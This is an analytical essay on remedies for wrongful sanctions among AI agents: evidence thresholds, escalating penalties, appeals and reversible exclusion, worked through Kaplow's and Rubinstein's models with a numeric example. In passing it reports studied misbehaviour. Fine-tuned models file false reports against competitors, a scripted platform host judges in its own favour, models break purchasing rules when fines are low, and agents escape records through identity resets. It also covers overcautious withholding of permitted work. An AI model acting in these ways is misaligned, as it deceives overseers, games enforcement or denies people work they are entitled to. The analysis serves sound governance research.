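# Graduated sanctions, appeals and evidence thresholds as remedies for wrongful punishment in societies of AI agents

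## How wrongful sanctions deter honest agents, and four remedies

A society of AI agents is a population of programs that belong to different owners, share a market, forum or other resource, and affect one another's results. Most of these agents are language models with tools and a goal, such as answering a company's customers, posting advertisements or buying office supplies. Each has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it. These societies need rules, and whoever enforces the rules will sometimes punish an agent that broke none. That agent loses money or access, and other honest agents may then hold back useful, permitted work because they could be punished too.

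An enforcer can limit the damage from wrongful sanctions by requiring stronger evidence, starting with small penalties, hearing appeals, or making exclusion reversible. Each remedy also makes it easier for harmful agents to keep doing harm, so the practical question is how many of them do so for each honest agent spared.

### Who sanctions whom, and why monitors err

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives two present-day examples of mixed societies, in which no single owner controls all the agents: marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, and personal agents that users release onto MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. A company can rewrite or switch off one of its own agents if it misbehaves, but in a mixed society the other parties can only impose a sanction, which is any penalty for a suspected violation, from a warning to expulsion.

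Different parties can hold the power to sanction. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents report one another to the platform, and a successful report removes the target, which earns nothing from then on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes leaving the penalty to an agent's trading partners. Once someone has verified a breach, each partner reduces the agent's standing in proportion to the breach. Sanctions also differ in what they take away. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists penalties on the reward signal an agent learns from, limits on capability (no access to certain tools, shared memory or message channels), and limits on participation.

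All of this depends on flags, the signals from a monitor or another agent that a violation may have occurred. Flags are often wrong because innocent conduct can look like a violation. In October 2026, Meta's automated security system suspended the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account during its nationwide demonstrations. According to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. Meta called the suspension a mistake. Fast reading in bursts is even weaker evidence of a violation among AI agents, because honest agents also read at machine speed.

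Cost is another source of error. Ye and Steinhardt checked reports with a very small language model because a large one would be too expensive at scale. Even the stronger model they used to label violations agreed with a costlier judge on only 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations.

Reporters can also lie. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some models on bad advice and insecure code, and in two of three simulated environments these models filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. The judge may be dishonest too. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) split ten agents in a simulated town among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. When they scripted the host to cheat, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about crimes by its own side. Because the script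 fixed that outcome in advance, the experiment shows what a central judge can do but doesn't measure how often real hosts cheat.

### Two errors and a running example

A wrongful sanction, or false positive, punishes an agent that did not break the rule. A missed offender, or false negative, is a harmful agent that escapes sanction. How often each occurs depends on the monitor and on how rare harmful agents are.

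Take 1,000 agents, 20 of them harmful and 980 honest, each of which acts once per round. In every round a monitor flags a harmful agent with probability 0.60 and an honest one with probability 0.02, independently of earlier rounds. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the monitor flags a harmful act than an innocent one, is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. That looks like a good monitor. Yet in an average round it flags 20 × 0.60 = 12 harmful agents and 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged agent is guilty is

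12 / (12 + 19.6) ≈ 38%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of harmful agents in the population. Before any flag, the odds that an agent is guilty are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 30, giving 30 to 49, or a 38% probability of guilt. If half the agents were harmful, a flag from the same monitor would mean a 97% probability of guilt.

If the platform expels every agent on its first flag, an honest agent survives 50 rounds with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the platform removes about 623 of the 980 honest agents. The first five rounds remove an average of 19.8 of the 20 harmful agents, along with about 94 honest ones. The other 45 rounds remove about 529 more honest agents but an average of only 0.2 harmful ones.

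These figures depend on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that nobody joins the society after the start. If harmful agents keep arriving, the later rounds do some good. The second is that errors are independent, which real errors seldom are. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that nominally separate agents may share an underlying model and its systematic errors. A monitor that misreads one agent's habits will probably misread them again in the next round, along with those of every copy. Wrongful sanctions then concentrate on a few kinds of agent, and a second flag adds less evidence than it would if errors were independent.

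### Chilling

Chilling is the withholding of useful, permitted actions by honest agents that might incur a sanction by mistake. The legal scholar Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, gives human examples, such as doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of an erroneous malpractice verdict, and a short model. A person goes ahead with a harmless act only if its benefit *b* exceeds the expected penalty:

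*b* > (chance of scrutiny) × (chance of a mistaken sanction once under scrutiny) × (size of the sanction).

In the running example, the two chances combine to 0.02. Suppose an agent loses 20 units of value if it is expelled, and the values of its useful acts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An average act is then worth 0.5, so expulsion is equivalent to losing 40 rounds of ordinary work. The expected penalty per act is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and the agent withholds every act worth less than that, which is 40% of them. Because these are its least valuable acts, the society loses only 16% of the total value.

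That loss is separate from the direct loss to the agents punished. In the first round, with everyone cautious in this way, the platform wrongly expels about 12 honest agents, who lose about 235 in total. Chilling adds a loss of about 78 in work that nobody does, spread over all 980 honest agents, and no log of sanctions records it. Caution also improves the record, because an agent that does nothing attracts no flag. If honest agents withhold 40% of their acts throughout, the platform expels about 444 of them in 50 rounds instead of 623. A fall in wrongful sanctions can therefore result from a better monitor or a more timid population. Kaplow notes that, conversely, a stricter standard of proof can raise the number of innocent people sanctioned, since more of them dare to act.

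The same penalty also deters harmful acts. An agent that expects a flag with probability 0.60 refrains from any harmful act that gains it less than 0.60 × 20 = 12. Cutting the loss from expulsion to 10 would halve the chilling, to 20% of useful acts, but would no longer deter harmful acts worth between 6 and 12. Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence when an agent chooses between a harmful act and a harmless one, because the harmless act carries its own risk of sanction. Here that lowers the bound only slightly, from 12 to (0.60 − 0.02) × 20 = 11.6. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) argues that chilling changes the problem, because the best standard of proof then has to weigh the harm encouraged by missing offenders against the good deterred by wrongful sanctions.

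### When the reasoning applies to language-model agents

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the penalty, remembers it and acts on it. Language models meet these conditions to varying degrees. Wrongful sanctions can still deter honest behavior through a model's own reasoning, its training or its operator.

Some models treat a stated penalty as a price for breaking a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a rule that required environmentally certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash picked a certified vendor every time. When the prompt added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it picked one in 34% of trials, and a likely audit with a $7,200 fine brought it back to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100% under the small fine.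 Under a softer wording of the rule and weak enforcement, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that a peer company had paid a fine raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. These purchases were forbidden, so it is an inference that penalties would also deter permitted actions, but a model that weighs the fine for a real violation could also weigh the risk of being fined by mistake.

Other results, however, suggest that penalties do not reliably change how models behave. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven frontier models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation at any model size. *Pressure,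 Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that a deterrent cue cut cheating by the model Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen.

Being punished may teach an agent as little as being warned does. In the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, sanctioned agents typically offended again within about an hour of game time, though one agent, prompted by its profile to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Johnson (2026), who proposes rules for agent-maintained knowledge bases in *Deliberative Curation*, also observes that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned one round earlier. Johnson expects agents that do remember to fall into a "safe contribution trap", in which they submit only bland material that nobody will dispute.

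Training can change a model's behaviour even if it remembers no particular sanctions, because training changes the model itself. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 91% for λ = 10. On difficult mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to 34%. Correct answers also fell, from about 89% of all problems to about 63%, so the model was withholding many answers it would have got right. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain from every question. These penalties applied to real mistakes, whereas training on a monitor's false positives would also discourage acts that were right.

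Penalties in training can avoid this outcome. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that a penalty alone drove task success to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing. When they combined the penalty with a reward for finishing the task, agents working at a command line committed 0.66 violations per episode instead of 3.71 and took about three times as many productive actions. However, their penalties came from exact rules about checkable actions, and a noisy monitor is not that precise.

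The operator is a person or a firm, so the ordinary argument about human deterrence applies however the model behaves. In November 2026 Google suspended the account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its coding agent. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called this a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems, unrelated to AI use, and that the developer had the account back within a day. By then other developers, whose accounts were untouched, were saying that they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts, and one expected to wait months before considering a Google model again. These are social media posts, not usage figures, but they fit the argument. The developers feared losing a whole account, with its email and photos, and a sanction that large deters people even when errors are rare. An operator who restricts or withdraws an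 agent for this reason stops the honest work it would have done, even if the agent itself never registers a threat.

### The four remedies

The expected penalty of 0.4 per useful act is the 0.02 chance of a wrongful sanction multiplied by the penalty of 20, and a remedy can reduce either number. Raising the evidence threshold, the strength of evidence required before a sanction, lowers the chance of a wrongful one. A platform might wait for a second flag, ask for a signed record of the act, or have a person review the case. These measures also lower the 0.60 chance of sanctioning harmful agents, which continue to act while the evidence builds up.

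Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or number of violations. Johnson's version starts with warnings, then limits how often an agent may act, then suspends its privileges, and finally bans it. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. Under this system, an honest agent loses far less than 20 the first time the monitor wrongly punishes it, but harmful agents also receive light penalties for their early offences. Graduated sanctions also depend on a record that stays attached to the agent. An offender can escape a bad record through an identity reset, returning under a new name or as a new copy, and its penalties then start again from the lowest level.

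An appeal is a second decision on a sanction, made at the request of the sanctioned agent or its operator. It lets the platform act on the original evidence and correct mistakes afterwards, reviewing only the cases that somebody contests. Guilty agents can appeal too, and some will succeed. Törnberg warns that appeals may reproduce existing biases unless they are genuinely independent, so it matters who decides them. If the sanction applies during the appeal, an agent that wins after a long wait has already suffered part of the harm.

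Reversible exclusion is removal that ends after a set time or that the platform can undo. An innocent agent can return without anyone admitting an error, but guilty agents return on the same terms unless return depends on some repair, as it does in *Law at the Speed of AI*. The agent's accounts and history must survive the exclusion, or it returns in name only. Quarantine is a milder measure that temporarily limits an agent's influence while someone examines a fault, without counting the fault as a violation. Johnson reserves it for agents that seem to be malfunctioning and sets a deadline, after which an unrepaired agent faces the ordinary graduated sanctions.

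## Theory: how strong the evidence should be

A platform that demands stronger evidence punishes fewer honest agents but lets more harmful ones carry on, so it needs a way to decide how much evidence to require. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, derives a rule for courts and other enforcers that sometimes mistake innocent acts for violations. Under this rule, the enforcer should keep lowering its evidence threshold as long as the harm this deters outweighs the value of the useful activity it discourages.

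### Kaplow's model

In the model, some people have a chance to do something harmful, and others have a chance to do something benign that an enforcer might mistake for harm, such as driving just under the speed limit. The enforcer announces its policy first. Each person then learns what their act would be worth to them and decides whether to go ahead. The enforcer examines a share of the acts without knowing which are harmful, and imposes a sanction if the evidence exceeds the threshold.

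The table gives the symbols and their values in the running example of 20 harmful and 980 honest agents. The example now also assumes that the gains from harmful acts are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| b | benefit of an act to whoever commits it | 0 to 20 if harmful, 0 to 1 if useful |
| h | harm that one harmful act does to others | left open |
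| γ | benign opportunities for each harmful one | 980 / 20 = 49 |
| f_H, f_B | density of benefits: the share of harmful or benign opportunities per unit of b | 1/20 and 1 |
| π | share of acts that the enforcer scrutinises | included in the next row |
| p_H, p_B | chance that a harmful or benign act, once scrutinised, leads to a sanction | π p_H = 0.60, π p_B = 0.02 |
| s | size of the sanction | 20 |

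People act only if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction. The least valuable harmful act that still goes ahead is therefore worth b_H = π p_H s = 12, and the least valuable benign one is worth b_B = π p_B s = 0.4. Social welfare W is the benefit of every act that goes ahead, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement, e:

W = ∫ (b − h) f_H(b) db + γ ∫ b f_B(b) db − e.

The first integral covers benefits above b_H and the second covers benefits above b_B. Kaplow counts an offender's gain as a benefit because it is often a real saving, such as avoiding the cost of cleaner production, but accepts that counting it is controversial for some crimes.

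Now lower the threshold slightly, so that p_H rises by a small amount ε. Weaker evidence also catches more benign acts, so p_B rises by rε, where r is the increase in p_B per unit increase in p_H. Two things follow:

- The expected sanction for harm rises by πsε. This deters f_H(b_H) × πsε harmful acts, and each one saves society h but costs the offender b_H.
- The expected sanction for benign acts rises by πsrε. This chills γ × f_B(b_B) × πsrε of them, and each one costs society b_B.

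At the best threshold the gain equals the loss. Cancelling πsε from both sides leaves

f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H) = γ × r × f_B(b_B) × b_B.

Kaplow proves that greater harm lowers the best evidence threshold and that a larger pool of benign acts raises it. The best threshold also depends on how many people are close to indifferent about acting, because only they change their behavior when the threshold changes. If nearly all harmful acts are worth far more to the people who commit them than the expected sanction, a lower threshold deters almost nobody and still discourages useful work.

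### Ranking evidence by its likelihood ratio

The term r is the inverse of the likelihood ratio for a case exactly at the threshold. If evidence at the threshold turns up 13 times as often after a harmful act as after a benign one, r is 1/13. Cases above the threshold have stronger evidence, so the average likelihood ratio across all sanctions is higher than the ratio at the threshold. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the threshold should move.

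An enforcer that wants to catch a given share of violations while sanctioning as few innocent acts as possible should also rank cases by likelihood ratio. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that it should start with the highest ratios and work down until it reaches that share. Any other rule would pass over some case in favour of one with a lower ratio, and swapping the two would catch as many violations while sanctioning fewer innocent acts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this result to deciding whether to block actions proposed by AI agents that use software tools.

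In the running example, suppose that the monitor's flags come in two strengths. A harmful agent draws a strong flag with probability 0.40 and a weak one with probability 0.20, while an honest agent draws them with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015. The total rates are still 0.60 and 0.02, but a strong flag has a likelihood ratio of 80 and a weak one only about 13. To catch half of all harmful acts, the platform should act on every strong flag and a random half of the weak ones, which sanctions 1.25% of honest acts. Ignoring one flag in six regardless of strength would also catch half, but would sanction 1.67% of honest acts.

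A stricter monitor ignores the weak flags. If every agent keeps acting, first-flag expulsion then removes about 217 honest agents in 50 rounds instead of 623. Each harmful agent commits an average of 2.5 harmful acts before its expulsion instead of 1.7, or about 17 more across all 20 harmful agents. The platform spares about 24 honest agents for each additional harmful act.

Kaplow's condition adds the effect on behaviour. Between the two monitors, r is 0.015 / 0.20 = 0.075. The harmful acts that only the laxer monitor deters are worth 10 on average, and the useful acts that only the laxer monitor chills are worth 0.25. The condition becomes

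(1/20) × (h − 10) = 49 × 0.075 × 1 × 0.25,

which gives h ≈ 28. Acting on weak flags is worthwhile only if a harmful act costs others more than that, or about 57 times the value of an average useful act.

### Deterrence alone, and "more likely than not"

Earlier economic models left out chilling. In the kind that Kaplow attributes to Polinsky and Shavell, among others, people choose only whether to do harm, and those who refrain may still suffer a mistaken sanction. A person then does harm if b − π p_H s > −π p_B s, or

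b > π (p_H − p_B) s.

Deterrence is greatest when the gap between p_H and p_B is widest, which happens when r = 1. The enforcer should therefore act on any evidence that is even slightly more common after a harmful act than after an innocent one. An earlier paper by Png (1986) also covers the effect of errors on how much of an activity people take up, but not how strong the evidence should be.

In the running example, the gap is 0.58 with weak flags and 0.395 without them, so under the deterrence-only rule the enforcer should use them whatever the size of the harm, h. Both kinds of error affect the same decision, so h cancels out. Kaplow shows that once mistaken sanctions also discourage useful acts, the two errors affect different decisions and the enforcer has to compare the losses they cause.

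Courts usually describe their standards as probabilities of guilt. American civil courts require that liability be more likely than not. Higher standards are "clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", which federal judges in a survey cited by Kaplow put at about 75% and 90% on average. A rule of this kind depends on how many acts of each sort people actually commit. For "more likely than not", the likelihood ratio at the threshold must equal

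γ × [1 − F_B(b_B)] / [1 − F_H(b_H)],

where F_B and F_H are the shares of benign and harmful opportunities that people pass up. A 75% standard multiplies this by 3 and a 90% standard by 9. Kaplow's condition, solved for the same ratio, is

1/r = γ × f_B(b_B) × b_B / [f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H)].

The two formulas share only the likelihood ratio and γ. The probability rule depends on how many people act, whereas Kaplow's condition depends on how many are close to changing their minds about acting and on what their acts are worth. The next table applies each rule to the running example, assuming for the probability rules that every agent acts.

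| Rule | Likelihood ratio required | Flags that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence only | 1 | strong and weak |
| More likely than not | 49 | strong |
| 75% probability of guilt | 147 | none |
| 90% probability of guilt | 441 | none |
| Kaplow's condition, h = 20 | 24.5 | strong |
| Kaplow's condition, h = 50 | 6.1 | strong and weak |

A strong flag means a 62% probability of guilt, and a weak flag means 21%. Under the 75% rule, the platform could never sanction anyone on a single flag, whether the accusation was spam or the theft of customers' savings.

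Probability rules can also give perverse results when agents respond to them. Suppose every useful act is worth 0.35. If the platform uses weak flags, the expected penalty is 0.4, so no honest agent acts and every sanctioned agent is guilty. If the platform ignores weak flags, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 and all 980 honest agents return to work. The platform then wrongly sanctions about five of them per round. Eight harmful agents are deterred, and the platform catches about five of the 12 that act, so the probability that a sanctioned agent is guilty drops from 100% to about 49%. A platform that judged itself by its error rate would therefore prefer to use weak flags, even though doing so ends all useful work. In the original example, where values are spread evenly, a higher threshold increases the number of wrongful sanctions only if honest agents are already withholding more than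 half of their acts.

This can also happen when the platform investigates only after someone notices harm, such as missing money. A higher threshold deters less harm, so there are more investigations in which an innocent agent can come under suspicion. In the running example, harmful acts rise from 8 to 12 per round when the platform drops weak flags. That would offset part of the protection for honest agents.

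### Penalty size and the quality of evidence

A platform worried about chilling could also keep its threshold and cut the penalty. The table compares the two approaches.

| Flags acted on | Penalty | Useful acts withheld | Harmful acts deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 20 | 40% | those gaining less than 12 |
| Strong only | 20 | 10% | those gaining less than 8 |
| Strong and weak | 5 | 10% | those gaining less than 3 |
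| Strong only | 30 | 15% | those gaining less than 12 |

Cutting the penalty to 5 reduces withholding as much as ignoring weak flags does, but it reduces deterrence far more. Changing the penalty scales deterrence and chilling together. When the platform acts on both weak and strong flags, the expected penalty for a harmful act is 30 times that for an honest one, whatever the size of the penalty. That ratio rises to 80 when the platform requires better evidence and acts only on strong flags.

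The last row illustrates Kaplow's conclusion from the model that an enforcer can reduce chilling without changing deterrence by raising the penalty and the evidence threshold together. Repeating the argument leads to the largest possible penalty even for minor offences, which conflicts with graduated sanctions, where penalties start small.

The argument depends on treating the sanction as a fine that costs society nothing, because somebody else receives the money. Expulsion destroys value, and Kaplow finds that the case for maximum penalties can then fail. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show what can replace it. Their model concerns a firm, such as a lender, that audits applicants who may fake their qualifications. Applicants respond only to p × Δ, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. A firm that ignores the harm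 to wrongly accused applicants therefore chooses the harshest penalty and the least detection. If that harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty for society is instead

Δ* = √[2(qα + c) / (κqα)],

where q is the share of honest applicants, α is how often an audit flags an honest applicant relative to a faker, c is the cost of detection and κ is the weight on harm to the wrongly accused. The profit from cheating does not appear in the formula. When cheating becomes more tempting, a planner who cares about the innocent should pay for more detection and leave the penalty alone.

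### When the harm is very large

Under Kaplow's condition, the threshold should fall as harm increases, other things being equal. Similarly, a cheap vaccine can be worth having against a serious disease even if a person has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it. The English judge Lord Denning took the opposite view in 1950, holding that graver crimes need clearer proof. Kaplow replies that higher stakes alone do not change the best threshold, which stays the same if the harm, the private benefits and the sanction all rise tenfold. It falls only when the harm grows relative to the useful activity at risk.

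In the running example, acting on weak flags becomes worthwhile when the harm h reaches about 28. Above about 67, the platform would do better to forbid the activity and expel everyone who tries it, because the harm from the acts it fails to deter exceeds the value of all the useful ones. If the platform also counts the 20 units that each wrongly expelled agent loses, acting on weak flags is never the best choice. On first-round figures, it should then ignore weak flags up to a harm of about 47 and forbid the activity above that.

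Large harms therefore do not always justify acting on weak evidence. Examining more acts may be better, because it finds cases with both strong and weak evidence, while lowering the threshold adds only weak cases. If the platform currently examines no more than two-thirds of acts, it could examine 50% more and still act only on strong flags. That would deter harmful acts that gain the agent up to 12, while discouraging 15% of useful acts instead of 40%. The extra monitoring costs money, which is why Kaplow treats the choice as a trade-off. No threshold deters an agent that stands to gain more than it can lose. If an agent loses 20 by being expelled, even certain expulsion will not deter a theft worth 1,000, so the platform has to prevent the theft itself.

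### When the platform does not know its agents

To apply Kaplow's condition, the platform must know how many agents are close to breaking the rule or to giving up useful work, and what their acts are worth. It will rarely know this. Kaplow points out that the "more likely than not" standard is no easier to apply properly, because a judge has to know how many harmful and benign acts people commit, which depends on the same facts. Kaplow's condition requires only one more quantity, the size of the harm, which an enforcer usually has to estimate anyway to set the penalty.

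A platform can learn by varying its policy, but it never sees what a deterred agent would have done. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate the resulting regret, which is the total value lost over T rounds compared with the best fixed audit policy. If agents can cheat in only one way and their temptations vary smoothly, regret grows roughly as √T. If many agents share exactly the same temptation, it can grow as T^(2/3), because the platform has to find the exact point at which each group stops cheating. Over 10,000 rounds, these rates give 100 and 464, up to constant factors. Copies of one language model are likely to form such groups, so a platform would learn more slowly about a society of AI agents than about a varied human population.

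Mistakes in this process are asymmetric. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simplest case, where all fakers face the same costs, welfare peaks at the lowest audit rate that deters them. Beyond that rate, more audits can only hurt honest applicants, who eventually stop applying.

An average error rate can also hide how errors are distributed among agents. Suppose half of the honest agents face a 4% risk of a mistaken flag and the other half face none, so the average is still 2%. The number of flags would be the same if everyone acted, but the exposed agents now withhold 80% of their acts, and the total value lost to chilling doubles from 78 to 157 per round. Kaplow finds that concentrated errors generally favour a higher threshold for this reason. A monitor that misreads the habits of one model would concentrate errors in this way.

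### Agents that do not respond to penalties

All of this assumes that agents weigh the expected penalty, and some evidently do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a simulation of pricing agents that learn by trial and error, in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that capable language-model agents also respond to liability and punishment. An accompanying interactive simulation lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how models adapt.

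In the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agent that received most of the sanctions kept offending, but that does not prove it ignored incentives. It gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even when a signed record could prove nearly every report, the expected loss was about 69 points, which was less than the gain. The agent's reasoning is stronger evidence that it ignored incentives. It treated being reported as more of the conflict that its profile told it to create, so a larger penalty might have made no difference.

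The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when reports depended on witnesses and 11 when they depended on the signed record. That fits the theory, since certain proof raises p_H. However, the prompt also told agents that proof was certain, and each condition had only five runs.

A small penalty might even backfire. Okamoto and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Bénabou and Tirole that a weak financial incentive can displace a moral reason to comply. If agents react this way, cutting the expected penalty to protect honest agents could increase violations, and Kaplow's model does not include this effect.

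If agents do not respond at all, there is neither deterrence nor chilling, and a sanction matters only for what it removes. The decision then resembles what Kaplow calls the regulation of future conduct, such as approving a drug, where the enforcer weighs the probability of each outcome by its consequences. Take the weak flags in the first round of the running example, which fall on about 4 harmful agents and 14.7 honest ones. If the platform lets them all stay and expels only on strong flags from then on, each harmful agent will commit about 2.5 more harmful acts and each honest one will do about 22 units' worth of useful work by round 50. Expelling them on the weak flag is better only if

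4 × 2.5 × h > 14.7 × 22,

or h > 32. The probability of guilt matters again here, but so does the harm, and a fixed 50% rule would still give the wrong answer whenever h exceeded 32. Accumulating flags over several rounds would improve the evidence before the platform had to decide.

### The objection that punishing the innocent is wrong in itself

Kaplow's model weighs total benefits against total harms, and many people would object that a platform may not punish an innocent party merely because the benefits are greater. Kaplow can count each wrongful sanction as an additional harm, but this does not always favour a higher evidence threshold, because raising the threshold sometimes produces more wrongful sanctions.

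A different reply is that missed offenders also hurt the innocent. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Laplace asked whether citizens had more to fear from the errors of the courts or from the crimes that wrongful acquittals would encourage. The philosopher Robert Nozick, usually a defender of individual rights, proposed judging a system by the total undeserved harm a person could expect from unjust punishment and from crime. This argument is persuasive when everyone faces both risks roughly equally, but less so for the operator of an agent that the monitor keeps wrongly flagging, who bears most of the errors so that others can be safer.

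An absolute ban on punishing the innocent would rule out all sanctions, because no monitor is perfect. A platform could instead cap each honest agent's risk of wrongful punishment and catch as many offenders as that cap allows. Suppose the cap is a 10% chance of wrongful expulsion over 50 rounds. The chance per round must stay below about 0.0021, which is less than half the rate that strong flags alone produce. Without better evidence, the platform would have to ignore 58% of its strong flags at random, and harmful agents would each commit an average of about six harmful acts before expulsion instead of 2.5.

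## Theory: warnings, escalating penalties and forgiveness

A platform that wants to keep each honest agent's risk of wrongful expulsion below 10% over 50 rounds can do better by waiting for more than one flag than by ignoring flags at random. If the platform in the running example expels an agent only on its third flag, of any strength, the risk is 7.8%, and a harmful agent commits an average of five harmful acts before removal, compared with six when flags are ignored at random. Expelling on the second strong flag cuts the risk to 2.6%, with the same average of five harmful acts.

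### Why several flags are better than one

Honest agents are flagged by chance, so they are seldom flagged repeatedly in a short time. One flag, with a likelihood ratio of 30, means only a 38% probability of guilt, but a second flag in the next round raises that to 95%, and a third in a row raises it to 99.8%.

Rounds without a flag count in the agent's favour. A harmful agent gets through a round unflagged with probability 0.40 and an honest one with probability 0.98, so each clean round divides the odds of guilt by 2.45. About four clean rounds cancel one flag. After three flags in ten rounds, the probability that the agent offends in every round is 51%, but after three flags in 50 rounds it is almost zero. The rate of flags separates accident from intent, and a simple count is only a rough substitute for it.

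Even a simple count helps a great deal, as the next table shows for 50 rounds in which everyone keeps acting.

| The platform expels on | Honest agents removed | Average harmful acts before removal |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 623 | 1.7 |
| Second flag | 259 | 3.3 |
| Third flag | 77 | 5.0 |
| Fourth flag | 17 | 6.7 |
| Second strong flag | 26 | 5.0 |

Waiting for a second flag before removing an agent spares about 11 honest agents for each additional harmful act, but waiting for a third spares only between five and six, and waiting for a fourth spares fewer than two. Requiring two strong flags works better than requiring three flags of any strength, because it removes a third as many honest agents for the same number of harmful acts.

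These figures assume independent errors. If the monitor misreads half of the honest agents 4% of the time and never misreads the rest, the third-flag rule removes about 158 honest agents instead of 77.

Counting flags also shifts the chilling effect onto agents that already have flags. For an honest agent with no flags and 50 rounds ahead of it, one useful act carries an expected penalty of about 0.07 instead of 0.4. Once the agent has two flags, the next is final and the expected penalty returns to 0.4. If everyone keeps working, about 182 honest agents are in that position by round 50. Deterrence shifts in the same way, because the first two flags carry no penalty. An agent that starts with no flags and plans only one or two harmful acts therefore risks no penalty.

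### Rubinstein's model of accidental offences

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, worked out how an enforcer should use a person's long record. In each period, the person chooses whether to commit an act that benefits them but harms society. Even if they refrain, the act happens by accident with probability α, as when a taxpayer forgets to declare some income. The enforcer sees the act but not the intention, and announces its policy in advance.

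If this happens only once, society has two bad options. Leniency invites everyone to offend on purpose, and severity hits people who had an accident. If it happens over and over, society can punish an act in period t + 1 only when the person's past rate of acts exceeds

α + √[2kα(1 − α) ln(ln t) / t],

where k is any number above 1. The second term is a margin for bad luck, and it shrinks because luck averages out over time. By a theorem of probability called the law of the iterated logarithm, an honest person's rate rises above this line only a finite number of times. Nobody can improve their long-run average by offending on purpose, so honesty is a best response and punishments of honest people eventually stop.

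The margin has to shrink at the right speed. Without a margin, society would keep punishing honest people forever. If the margin stayed fixed at ε, a person could add deliberate offences at a rate of ε/2 and almost surely be punished only finitely many times.

In the running example α is 0.02. With k close to 1, the line after 50 rounds is at 5.3%, or 2.6 flags, so an agent with three flags on its record would receive a sanction for the next one. After 10,000 rounds the line is at 2.3%, or about 230 flags, compared with the 200 expected for an honest agent. A harmful act raises the chance of a flag by 0.58, so an agent can offend about once in 18 rounds without crossing the 50-round line, but only about once in 200 without crossing the 10,000-round line. The platform can therefore catch an agent that offends rarely if it keeps a long record.

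Several of the model's assumptions matter for AI agents:

- Each punishment is a fixed penalty for one period. A few early mistakes then vanish from the long-run average, but if the penalty is expulsion, the first mistake is final. Early mistakes are also likely, because after ten rounds a single earlier flag already puts an agent over the line. The rule suits fines and temporary limits better than removal.
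- People care only about their long-run average, so a punishment in the distant future deters as much as one tomorrow.
- Society knows α, and it is the same for everyone. An honest agent that the monitor misreads 4% of the time would typically be over the line from about round 160 onwards.
- An accident is an act that really happened. Rasmusen (2001) points out in notes on the model that this fits underpaid tax, where the person gains either way, but not punishment for something that never occurred.

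False flags fall under the case that Rasmusen excludes. The counting argument still holds because it depends only on frequencies, but an honest agent that is falsely flagged has no accidental gain to offset the sanction.

### Reviews and the expiry of flags

*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) allows for people who value the present more than the future. An employer sees whether each period ends in success or failure, but not how hard the agent works. The employer pays a steady wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If honest effort succeeds with probability a, the agent passes with at least Ra − B successes, where B is the allowance for bad luck. An agent that fails goes through a penalty phase of M periods, in which both sides pursue their short-term interest, and then starts again with a clean record.

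The result depends on how B grows as reviews get longer. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an honest agent fails is at most

R a(1 − a) / B².

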